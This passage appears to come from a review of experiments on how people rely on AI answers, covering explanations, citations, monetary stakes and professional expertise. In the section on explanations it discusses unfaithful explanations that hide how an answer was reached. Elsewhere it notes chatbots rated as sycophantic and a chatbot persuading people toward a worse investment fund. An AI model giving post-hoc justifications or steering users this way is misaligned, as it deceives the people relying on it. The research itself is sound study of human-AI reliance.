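| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column averages a person's success on right and wrong answers, which were equally common. People shown only bare answers did worse than chance because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. On such questions, the wrong answer often sounds more plausible than the right one.

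Adding an explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by nearly 5, but the paper reports no significant difference between the two increases. Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. Without sources, explanations of right answers scored 5.52 and explanations of wrong answers 5.51. Bare answers scored below 3, so people clearly valued explanations, but on average they could not tell good justifications from bad ones.

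Explanations left people slightly more accurate overall, and they would have helped more if Theta had been more reliable. If 80% of its answers had been right and acceptance rates had stayed the same, people would have decided correctly 58% of the time without explanations and 66% with them. But someone who accepted every answer would have been right 80% of the time. Most of the gain comes from less underreliance, and an assistant could reduce underreliance without helping readers spot its mistakes.

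Explanations can also discourage people from asking follow-up questions that might expose an error. After a wrong answer, 65% of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question if the answer came without an explanation, compared with 28% if it came with one.

### Sources and contradictions

Sources, unlike explanations, helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Sources alone raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. But when people saw both sources and an explanation, they accepted 77% of wrong answers, nearly as many as when they saw neither.

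The links in this experiment were unusually good, leading to real, relevant pages that tended to be accurate. Anyone who opened them had a fair chance of finding the right answer, but participants opened a link for only about a quarter of the responses that had any, and 189 of the 308 never opened one.

When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37% of the time and went along with Theta's wrong answer the other 63%. People who had sources but didn't open them gave the right answer 24% of the time. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with.

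Contradictions were the other feature that made people less likely to accept wrong answers. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One gave Brazil's share of South America's population as more than two-thirds, but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share roughly half. People accepted wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent.

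A contradiction is a useful warning because a reader can spot it without knowing anything about the subject. But the evidence that contradictions change people's minds comes from three questions, and the researchers did not assign contradictions at random, so those questions may just have been easier. A consistent explanation can still be false throughout, so the absence of contradictions is only weak evidence that the answer is correct.

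### Longer explanations and more complex answers

Longer explanations might make errors harder to notice if they raise confidence, but very short ones may leave too little to examine. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for a length that works best. They had 24 professionals judge a model's answers to 15 reasoning problems, such as whether a statement depends on a particular assumption. The answers ranged from 42 to 150 words, and each gave an analysis followed by a yes-or-no conclusion.

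When the answer was right, people judged it correctly 71 to 81% of the time, depending on its length. When it was wrong, they judged it correctly an estimated 25% of the time for short answers, 54% for medium ones and 31% for long ones. Medium length seems to have helped people spot errors, but only seven answers contained errors, a few at each length, so the errors in the medium answers may have been easier to see for other reasons. The estimates are also imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 36 to 71% for medium answers and 17 to 49% for long ones.

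Friedman and colleagues created errors by changing only the conclusion and leaving the analysis intact, so a reader could in principle have caught them by noticing that the conclusion did not follow. Even at the length where people did best, they missed almost half of these errors, although their whole task was to look for them.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian research agency CSIRO, compared showing people an explanation of an AI answer with showing them its source text. Their 162 participants checked details, such as where a study took place and what it found, that an AI system had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the details were plausible errors that the model had invented at the researchers' request. One group could consult the full article, another saw the three passages that a search program rated most relevant, and the third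 read an AI-written explanation.

| Available for checking | Answers accepted | Correct judgements | Errors caught (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 71.5% | 85.7% | 74% |
| Three passages | 64.7% | 83.1% | 81% |
| AI explanation | 86.5% | 80.8% | 41% |

The last column follows from the other two if exactly 30% of the details were wrong. People with explanations accepted nearly all the right answers but also more than half of the wrong ones. The gains largely offset the losses, so the groups did not differ significantly in their overall share of correct judgements. People with explanations were as confident in their judgements as everyone else, and they were the fastest, taking 25 seconds over a correct judgement, compared with 33 for those with passages and 46 for those with the full article.

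The harm occurred mainly with complex answers. For simple details, such as a location, the type of support made no detectable difference to accuracy. For lists and summaries, people with AI explanations accepted more answers than either of the other groups and were less accurate than people with the full article. Checking a summary means comparing it with several parts of a text, so accepting the AI's explanation saves more work than it does for a simple detail. This analysis was exploratory and covered only five kinds of detail.

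The experiment may exaggerate how much damage explanations usually do. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether the answer was correct, so participants had good reason to treat a favourable explanation as a second opinion. In fact, the researchers had instructed the model to justify the answer it was given, although it sometimes rejected a wrong one anyway. Explanations that argue both sides may be less misleading.

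### Citations that few people open

A citation can help readers by leading them to the evidence, as Irons and colleagues' passages did. It can also be a surface cue, if readers take its presence as a sign that somebody has done the research.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Answers came with no citations, one or five, depending on the group. Some people saw citations that a web search had found for their answer, while others saw links taken at random from earlier participants' questions. Citations raised trust, but five citations raised it no more than one did. Random citations earned less trust than relevant ones, so people were at least somewhat sensitive to citation quality.

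Participants could see where a citation led just by moving the mouse over its number, but they did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%. Those who checked trusted the answers less, perhaps because they checked answers they already doubted or because they disliked what they found. When people checked random citations, they trusted the answer about as much as one with no citations, so random citations seem to raise trust only when people don't check them.

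Li and Aral found that people were even less sensitive to quality. Their participants read AI-generated search results on subjects such as gun control and vaccine schedules. Links to references increased trust and willingness to share the result with a friend, and broken or invented links had the same effect as valid ones. The increase was larger among people with less education.

Users comparing AI search systems also tended to prefer answers with more citations, even when the citations were irrelevant. *Search Arena* (2025) estimated that citations supporting a claim had a coefficient of 0.29 for user preference, compared with 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) finds that how often chatbots cite sources does not track how accurate they are, so citation frequency is a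 poor basis for choosing a system.

These results seem to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that sources reduce reliance on wrong answers. Part of the difference is that Ding's and Li's teams asked people how much they trusted an answer, while Kim's team recorded whether people adopted it. Kim's team also supplied good links and asked people not to search elsewhere, which made the links the obvious place to look. Their participants' confidence rose when sources were present, even for wrong answers, which fits the other studies. So sources can make people more confident in general while helping the minority who open them to reject particular errors.

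It is less clear how often people open sources outside such experiments. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to use nine AI systems and evaluate the accuracy of the answers. The instructions did not mention references. ChatGPT's references attracted the most attention, but students hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. Satisfaction with most systems was still above 4 out of 5. Twelve students are too few for precise rates, but the result resembles those of the larger experiments.

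In a survey of 1,000 US adults who use AI, Warren and colleagues found that about 95% said they verified answers at least some of the time, and reviewing the AI's sources was one of the most common methods. That figure could include people who check only one answer in twenty.

### When an explanation gives a reader something to test

The best argument for explanations is that they give a reader more to test. She may have no means of judging a bare answer, but she may know that a claim in the explanation is false, or see that the claims don't fit together. A reader could notice a problem in the answer about Brazil this way, but could not have done so from a bare "yes".

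Supporting evidence that is easy to inspect can help people tell correct claims from incorrect ones. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that connected a chatbot's claims about a dataset to the analysis behind them. Compared with having no explanation, people who had these citations tended to rate correct claims as more accurate and incorrect claims as less accurate. The explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment did not clearly produce this improvement.

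In the same research, some participants saw computer code instead of citations. Citations lowered people's ratings of incorrect claims more than code did, presumably because a window showing the steps and results was easier to understand. Code may contain everything needed to find an error, but it is little help to readers who can't follow it.

Being able to follow an answer's steps is not always enough to judge it well, because people must also make the effort to check them. In Warren and colleagues' physics problem, a force of 4 newtons pushes a 2-kilogram block, so the correct acceleration is 4 ÷ 2 = 2 metres per second squared. The wrong answer used the formula "acceleration equals mass times force" and gave 8. Anyone who remembered Newton's second law could have seen the mistake. Yet among people who saw a confidence indicator, the gap between ratings of right and wrong answers was not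 detectably larger for this problem than for the houseplant question, where the chatbot just listed instructions.

The argument also assumes that the stated steps are the ones that produced the answer. Researchers call an explanation unfaithful if it does not reflect how the model reached its answer. Kim and colleagues point out that the explanations chatbots give by default offer evidence for an answer and need not describe the process behind it. In their experiment, the researchers chose each answer first and then asked ChatGPT why it was correct, so the explanations could not have described how the answer was reached. Irons and colleagues did much the same. Readers found the explanations persuasive in both experiments.

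Unfaithful explanations can hide the step that went wrong. In the paracetamol example, the assistant's real working would show the nurse that it had treated 40 pounds as 40 kilograms. But if it writes an explanation to fit its answer of 600 milligrams, it might give the correct weight of 18 kilograms and a dose of 33 milligrams per kilogram. The arithmetic is correct, but the explanation doesn't show the original mistake. A nurse who knows the usual dose would still object, but a parent probably would not.

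Faithfulness matters less when an explanation's steps prove the answer, as 7 × 13 = 91 proves that 91 is not prime. Most explanations offer weaker support. An assistant might say it recommends a hotel because it is quiet and close to the station, when it actually chose the hotel because it came first in the search results. A traveller who checks both reasons will find that they are true, but won't know that there was a better hotel further down the list.

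## Whether high stakes make people more careful

Most participants in the experiments described so far lost little or nothing by accepting a wrong answer. A common view is that people check more when mistakes have worse consequences for them. This fits the elaboration likelihood model, in which people think harder when the outcome matters to them.

So does simple arithmetic. If a check would reveal any mistake, it is worth making when

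chance that the answer is wrong × cost of acting on a wrong answer > cost of checking

Suppose someone thinks an answer has a 20% chance of being wrong. If a mistake would cost $1, a check is worth up to 20 cents, which is less than most people would want for a five-minute search. If a mistake would cost $1,000, a check is worth up to $200. But people have to use their own estimate of that chance, and someone who puts it at 0.1% will think the check is worth only $1, even with $1,000 at stake. Higher stakes may therefore do little to make people check answers they are wrongly sure of.

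### Saying "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether money makes people more willing to admit they don't know something when an AI offers them an answer. In five experiments with 3,132 people in total, participants were given six questions and could decline to answer any of them. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or the vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, and the AI model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got nearly all the questions wrong.

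In the first experiment, people declined 36% of the questions when they had no AI and 6% when they could consult one. The AI failed to respond to about one in ten requests, so the team repeated the experiment with stored wrong answers. In this repeat, Study 1b, people declined 44% of the questions without AI and 3% with it.

Participants' answers had no consequences in these two experiments. In the other three, half the participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In Study 2, they read this rule once, at the start. In Studies 3 and 4, they saw a reminder at every question. In Study 4, the AI's answer also appeared automatically, as it now often does in search engines, rather than only when people asked for it.

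| Experiment | AI advice | Declined, no money at stake | Declined, money at stake | Right, no money at stake | Right, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | None | 17% | 21% | 28% | 33% |
| Study 2 | On request | 1% | 2% | 10% | 17% |
| Study 3 | None | 32% | 41% | 28% | 27% |
| Study 3 | On request | 2% | 8% | 11% | 16% |
| Study 4 | None | 35% | 39% | 27% | 27% |
| Study 4 | Automatic | 1% | 7% | 7% | 14% |

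Money made people with AI decline slightly more often in Studies 3 and 4, but they never declined more than 8% of the time. The researchers had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on declining, but they found no significant evidence of this in any of the three experiments.

Money had a larger effect on accuracy. The wrong advice was the same with or without money at stake, so people who got more answers right must have relied on it less. When people could choose whether to see the advice, those with money at stake also asked for it less often, for example 4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3 in Study 3. They still did much worse than people who had no AI.

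In Study 3, where money was at stake, people with AI got 16% of the questions right and 76% wrong, losing about 36 cents over six questions. People without AI got 27% right and 32% wrong, losing about 3 cents. Both groups would have done better on average by declining every question, since they would have lost nothing.

The confidence ratings in Study 2 suggest why so few did. With no money at stake, people without AI had an average confidence of 29.6 out of 100, close to the 28% of answers they got right. People with AI averaged 75.9 but got only 10% right. Putting money at stake barely changed their confidence, which averaged 73.5.

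Under the payment rule, answering earns money on average whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, so someone who is 74% confident would expect to gain by answering. Many of the people with AI may therefore have cared about the money and still answered, because they overestimated their chance of being right.

### Why the advice was wrong

Marcoccia and colleagues used wrong advice to rule out the possibility that people stopped declining because they had found a reliable source. If the AI had usually been right, following it would have been sensible, and nobody could have told whether people were relying on a good source or had stopped thinking.

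The researchers knew that the AI was unreliable on these questions, but the participants had little way of knowing. Someone whose own chatbot is usually right about films could sensibly have expected the same here and answered instead of declining. Still, the experiments show that people mostly failed to recognise bad answers, and that a bad answer could replace a good one. People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have given up answers that they knew or could have worked out.

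Accuracy fell because of how the researchers picked the questions, so the drop can't be used to predict what happens with an accurate assistant. If an assistant were right 90% of the time, people who followed it on every question would get 90% right, and declining would mostly mean giving up correct answers. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people decline as rarely when the advice is usually right. They also tried three newer models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three got Monica's car wrong (it is a blue Toyota Aygo), but they were often right about the rest.

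### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They looked for it in three experiments that mixed right and wrong advice on puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each puzzle suggests an obvious answer that is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

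Participants could choose to consult ChatGPT in a window beside the puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the obvious wrong answer to others, with a short justification each time. In the first experiment, 359 people took part in a laboratory, about a third of them without AI. The third experiment, with 450 people online, tested whether pay and feedback would help. One group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had solved it.

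| Group | Solved without AI | Solved when AI was right | Solved when AI was wrong | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 92.2% | 57.7% |

The last two columns cover only the puzzles on which people consulted the AI, just over half of them in the first experiment. When people did consult it, they barely distinguished right advice from wrong, following 93% of the right advice and 80% of the wrong. Access to the AI also raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

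Pay and feedback made people reject wrong advice more than twice as often and follow right advice slightly more often, so they became better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. They still followed wrong advice more than half the time.

The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the money, because the same people got both pay and feedback. Feedback may well account for much of it. A person who learns after each puzzle whether she was right soon finds out that the AI makes mistakes, but people who can't check an answer seldom get this information. The puzzles were also unusually easy to check. Anyone who tries a ball at 10 cents and a bat at $1.10 will see that they cost $1.20 together, so a little extra effort exposes the error. But people who haven't seen the film can't work out what car Monica drives, however hard they try. This may be partly why money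 helped less on the film questions, where people got no more than 17% right with the AI's help.

Time pressure makes mistakes more likely without making their consequences worse. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle cut the share of puzzles that people solved without AI from 47% to 33%. People with the limit consulted the AI about as often as people without it (50% of the time, against 54%), and they were no more likely to follow its wrong answers. Among people who used the AI at least twice, those with the limit solved 71% of the puzzles when the AI was right and 12% when it was wrong. Relying on the AI under time pressure therefore helped or hurt a lot depending on whether its answer was right, which the participants did not know.

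"Surrender" is a strong word for this behaviour. Shaw and Nave infer it mainly from people doing well when the AI was right and badly when it was wrong, but the same would be true of anyone who consults a source they reasonably believe is reliable. In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender*, Shaw accepts that using AI is not irrational in itself and improves judgement in many settings, and describes the experiments as a clean demonstration of the phenomenon, not a complete account of how people use AI.

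### Trusting an adviser and following the advice

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who said they trusted AI more also consulted it more and followed more of its wrong advice. People's statements about AI and human advisers may predict their behavior less well than their stated trust in AI does.

Musso notes in *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* that people may prefer human advisers to AI ones, but that it is unclear whether this preference affects how much they use the advice they get. The preference probably matters most when people can choose between the two. Someone who has only an AI's advice, and could win or lose money in the next round, may wish the advice had come from a person but still think it better than none. So people who express algorithm aversion do not necessarily underrely on AI advice. For instance, teachers who say in a survey that they doubt an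 AI's marks may still enter them.

People can also trust one kind of adviser more than another without acting differently. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants decided on a donation after discussing it with a chatbot, discussing it with another person or getting no advice. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and also as more sycophantic. Donations did not differ between the three groups. They depend largely on what a person cares about, so perhaps neither kind of adviser had much chance of changing them.

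Advice had a much larger effect on a choice between two investment funds, one of which was strictly better than the other. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, found that a chatbot raised the share of people choosing the better fund by over 20 percentage points when it promoted that fund, and lowered the share by almost 30 points when it promoted the worse one. Human advisers, who had a financial incentive to persuade, influenced people less. Telling some participants that the chatbot belonged to a bank that could profit from their choice did not measurably reduce its influence. The investments were fictional (University of Bayreuth press release, 2026), so people may have looked less closely than they would have with their own savings.

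### Surprising advice about serious matters

High stakes can also make people warier of advice that is right. *People trust human nurses more than AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment by Asheley Landrum, Nitin Verma and Amanda Kehrberg in which 1,502 US adults read fictional health conversations. Depending on the group, the advice came from a human nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. One conversation was about eating eggs while trying to lower cholesterol, and the other, with higher stakes, was about whether to seek emergency care for chest discomfort. In each case, some people read advice that fitted common expectations and others read advice that went against them, but all the advice was medically accurate.

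People rated the credibility of the advice on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.53 for advice from the human nurse, 3.21 for advice from ChatGPT and 3.13 for advice from the AI nurse. Intuitive advice averaged 3.46 and counterintuitive advice 3.12. The headline of Dolan's article says that intuitiveness matters most, but it made about as much difference to these averages as the source of the advice did.

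Counterintuitive advice lost more credibility in the conversation about chest discomfort than in the one about eggs. When more was at risk, people seem to have given more weight to whether the advice matched what they already believed. More careful people might instead have looked harder for signs of whether it was right. All of the advice was accurate, so relying more on prior beliefs could only make people trust correct advice less.

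Their reaction may still be a sensible habit. Surprising medical claims are probably wrong more often than familiar ones, and wanting better evidence for them is reasonable when a mistake could be fatal. The two conversations also differed in topic as well as risk, and people may hold stronger views about chest pain than about eggs. Participants were also rating advice to somebody else in a made-up situation, and Landrum makes a similar point about hypothetical cases. Landrum suggests that an AI giving surprising advice on a serious matter should explain the reasons and the source, but wonders whether the content of a justification would persuade people or merely its presence. The experiments in which readers rated justifications for right and wrong answers alike give reason to worry about this.

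### When people check

None of this evidence directly shows whether people check more when more is at stake. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether participants looked elsewhere for an answer, and Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside help. Yazan's team tracked checking closely but offered everyone the same small reward of 10 pence a question, so the results cannot show whether a larger reward would lead to more checking.

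Whether people checked a chatbot's answer depended on their general trust in chatbots and on how hard they thought the question was for the chatbot. The harder they thought it was, the more likely they were to visit ordinary websites, as we would expect if checking is more worthwhile when an error is more likely. But these judgements were a poor guide to the chatbot's errors. People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot tended to disagree with its answer whether it was right or wrong. As a result, they got more answers right when the chatbot was wrong and fewer when it was right.

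In Yazan and colleagues' study, the chatbot's answers always included working links, but only about 1% of the ordinary web pages participants visited were ones it had linked to. Participants who consulted other AI tools were more accurate overall. This may be because a second system was less likely to make the same mistake, but participants chose whether to consult one, so those who did may also have differed in other ways that made them more accurate.

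People agreed with the chatbot's wrong answers more often when it opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis than when its tone was neutral. The friendly tone did not detectably change how often people opened another page to check an answer.

A serious subject may not be enough to make people check an AI's answers. Yazan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with medical questions, in which people with access to an AI checked other sources less than people without one and got fewer answers right. Searching the web reduced blind agreement with the AI, but not enough to close the gap. However, the participants were answering questions for a study, not deciding on their own treatment.

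### From ten cents to a lawsuit

People could win or lose at most 60 cents on the film questions, while an auditor who approves false accounts can face a fine, a lawsuit or the loss of a career. The small effect of a few cents is therefore not a reliable estimate of the effect of liability. Marcoccia and colleagues say that larger stakes, or a threat to someone's reputation, might have more effect.

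Higher stakes probably make professionals more careful too. Even tiny payments made people rely less on wrong advice, so they had been overrelying on it partly because they weren't trying hard enough, and a professional with much more to lose should try harder. But misplaced confidence is also a problem for professionals. A doctor who is sure that an AI has read a scan correctly sees little reason to look again, however large the damages for a missed tumour.

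Liability also works differently from a payment for each answer, because it is uncertain and usually comes late. Suppose a discovered mistake would cost an accountant $50,000, and the chance that any one answer is wrong and someone finds out is 1 in 10,000. The expected cost of not checking that answer is $5, which is less than the value of a few minutes of the accountant's time. The risk becomes serious over thousands of answers, but the accountant decides whether to check them one at a time. A professional may also learn of an error years later or never, whereas Shaw and Nave's participants learned of theirs within seconds.

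Professionals also often have to justify their decisions to someone else. Marcoccia and colleagues cite research from 2000 in which making people accountable for the accuracy of their work reduced automation bias. Such accountability is closer to a professional's situation than a 10-cent bonus is, but its effect depends heavily on what people have to account for. If an employer blames staff for overriding an approved AI system and forgives them for following it, employees are safest accepting its answers, even those they suspect are wrong.

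Participants in the film experiments could also say "I don't know" without penalty, which is seldom possible at work. A teacher has to give every essay a mark, and an auditor who cannot reach a conclusion has to explain why to the client. On the other hand, professionals can check an answer with colleagues and files, sometimes over several weeks, while the participants were completing a short online survey for a base payment of 30 pence.

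## What expertise changes

Most people in these experiments answered questions outside their own field, but people who review AI output at work usually know the subject. Some laws depend on that knowledge. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) note in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* that the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee AI systems in high-risk areas such as healthcare, and to accept or reject their output.

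### Four things called expertise

"Expertise" can mean at least four things here, and each should affect reliance differently.

| Kind of expertise | Example | Expected overreliance | Expected underreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the subject | A radiologist knows what pneumonia looks like on an X-ray | Lower | Lower |
| Skill with AI tools | She knows which findings the software tends to miss | Lower | Lower |
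| Belief in her own knowledge | She thinks she rarely misreads an X-ray | Lower | Higher |
| Expertise she attributes to the AI | She thinks the software reads X-rays better than most doctors | Higher | Lower |

Knowing the subject should help a person tell right answers from wrong ones. Skill with AI tools can also help if she has learned which answers to doubt. If she has learned only that AI makes mistakes, she will probably reject more answers, both right and wrong. Her beliefs about herself and about the AI also affect how readily she accepts answers, but they don't help her identify the wrong ones.

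Knowledge and confidence often go together. A doctor with twenty years' experience has seen more cases than a junior colleague and is probably also surer of herself. If senior doctors follow an AI's advice less often, they may be better at spotting its errors or just more stubborn. Researchers can tell which only if they measure how often doctors follow correct advice separately from how often they follow wrong advice.

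### How a novice can judge an expert

Deciding how much expertise to attribute to an AI is a version of a problem that the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), in which a novice has to decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. She lacks the knowledge to weigh their reasons as another expert would. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence she might still use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records.

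A novice who can't follow a technical argument may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other struggles. Goldman thought this gave the novice some reason to favour the better debater. With AI it is weak evidence, because a language model can answer almost any objection smoothly, whether or not it is right. If the novice can check an argument in full, such as 7 × 13 = 91, it doesn't matter whether a machine or a person made it.

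Agreement among experts counts as evidence only if they reached their views at least partly independently. In Goldman's example, a guru's followers repeat whatever the guru believes, so their number adds no evidence. Asking the same chatbot twice is similar, and even different chatbots have learned from much of the same text. The three newer models that Marcoccia and colleagues tried all gave wrong answers about Monica's car. A second opinion from another model therefore has some value, but less than one from a person who has seen the film.

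Credentials show that people with the relevant knowledge have tested the expert. Many models pass professional exams, but examiners write those exams for people. A person who passes a medical exam can almost certainly do many easier things it did not cover, while a model may not be able to. A regulator's approval of an AI product for one medical task is a better credential, but only for that task.

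The company that runs an AI may profit from its advice, even though the AI itself earns no commission. Novices can often find out which company runs the AI, but Greubel and colleagues' experiment suggests that knowing this may not make them warier.

Track records are the most promising of the five. A novice can't predict an eclipse, but she can see whether it comes when an astronomer said it would. Testers can also run an AI on thousands of cases with known answers, which would be impractical with a human expert. An ordinary user rarely has such a record, because she remembers hundreds of answers that seemed fine but never learned how many were right.

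Even a record of correct answers can mislead if it is short. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. A system that errs 30% of the time has only about a 3% chance of getting ten in a row right, so the radiologists had good reason to think this one was more accurate than it was.

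### Experience and wrong advice

Experience protected Dratsch's radiologists only partly, according to the figures in *Augmentation or erosion?*:

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists with different levels of experience did about equally well when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced rated more than twice as many mammograms correctly as the least experienced, but still got over half wrong.

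Other studies of medical images also find that experience helps people resist wrong advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with radiology residents, included some cases with a deliberately wrong estimate of breast cancer risk. The residents chose the right next step for the patient in 84% of cases with a correct estimate and 67% with a wrong one. Accuracy fell among residents early in their training but stayed about the same among advanced residents.

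Knowledge also affects how people use an explanation. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, published by Columbia's department of biomedical informatics, describes a study led by Orson Xu in which nearly 800 people diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool. The tool's written explanations improved lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. Primary care physicians remained about as accurate as before, even when bad advice came with a convincing explanation. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. Xu argues that experts can test an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced users may treat it as part of the evidence.

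*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* supports this, finding that an explanation of the model's reasoning helped physicians spot and correct its errors. But more experience does not always make explanations more useful. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), explanations made dermatologists more accurate than AI predictions alone did, and the size of the gain was unrelated to their experience. Perhaps doctors need enough knowledge to test an explanation, but experience beyond that adds little.

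Less experienced doctors also have more to gain from an AI that is right. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study on finding collapsed lungs in X-rays, notes that the benefit and the risk apply to the same junior doctors. Emergency medicine specialists in the study also benefited, improving by 42.6 percentage points on subtle cases.

### Pathologists and the pull of a number

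In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied experience and confidence together. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. This percentage matters because some genetic tests are unreliable when it is too low. The experts first worked alone and then, after a two-week break, judged the same images with an AI's estimates. In each round, half the images had a ten-second time limit. The AI was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

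The AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Rosbach and colleagues also counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. By that measure, following the AI introduced slightly more errors than it corrected. In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, or about 7%, an expert who had been on the right side followed the AI to the wrong one. In 29 others, an expert followed the AI from the wrong side to the right one.

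An expert could make this mistake only on images where she had been right and the AI was wrong, so the rate on those images must be higher than 7%. But the AI may not have caused all of these mistakes, because anyone who estimates the same image twice will sometimes give answers on different sides of 25%. No group repeated the task without AI to measure how often that happens.

Rosbach and colleagues also looked for anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has seen. In their statistical model of the experts' final estimates, the experts' own first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. With the ten-second limit, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48. Giving weight to a second opinion is usually sensible, but the experts also moved towards the AI's estimate when it was worse than their own, though less than when it was better.

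The researchers scored experts' reliance on the AI from 0 to 1, using a measure similar to the weight of advice. They sorted people into four bands, from under 5 to over 15 years of experience, and the score fell by 0.06 with each step up. People in the top band scored about 0.18 lower than equally confident people in the bottom one, but only two of the 28 participants had under five years' experience. Reliance was also slightly lower when people were more confident in their unaided estimates, and higher when they were more confident in their AI-assisted ones, perhaps because they felt surer when they agreed with the AI.

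The score doesn't account for whether the AI was right. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that experienced pathologists may resist both good and bad advice, so the result is as consistent with stubbornness as with skill.

### Doctors trained to use AI

Skill with AI tools did not prevent overreliance in a randomised trial in Pakistan. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the 44 physicians who took part in 2025 had first completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

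| Recommendations | Diagnostic reasoning score | Correct first-choice diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| No deliberate errors | 84.9% | 90.5% |
| Errors in three of six cases | 73.3% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the errors lowered the reasoning score by 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). If they lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the drop may have been even larger among those who read the wrong advice.

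But the comparison group had good AI advice, and nobody worked without AI, so some of the 14-point gap may reflect help the other physicians missed rather than harm from the errors. All the physicians were also trained, so the trial can't show whether the course helped. It may have, though clearly not enough to close the gap.

Vinas and colleagues gave doctors evidence that an AI was wrong and tested whether they learned from it. In their first experiment, 105 physicians each decided whether to give a fictitious drug to 60 patients, one at a time. An AI had supposedly labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. In fact, the drug worked equally well in both groups, with 70% of patients recovering with it and 20% without it. After each decision, the physician saw whether the patient had recovered.

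The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. At the end, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct answer was 50 for both. In a second experiment with 118 physicians, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for patients labelled highly sensitive and 47.2 for the others.

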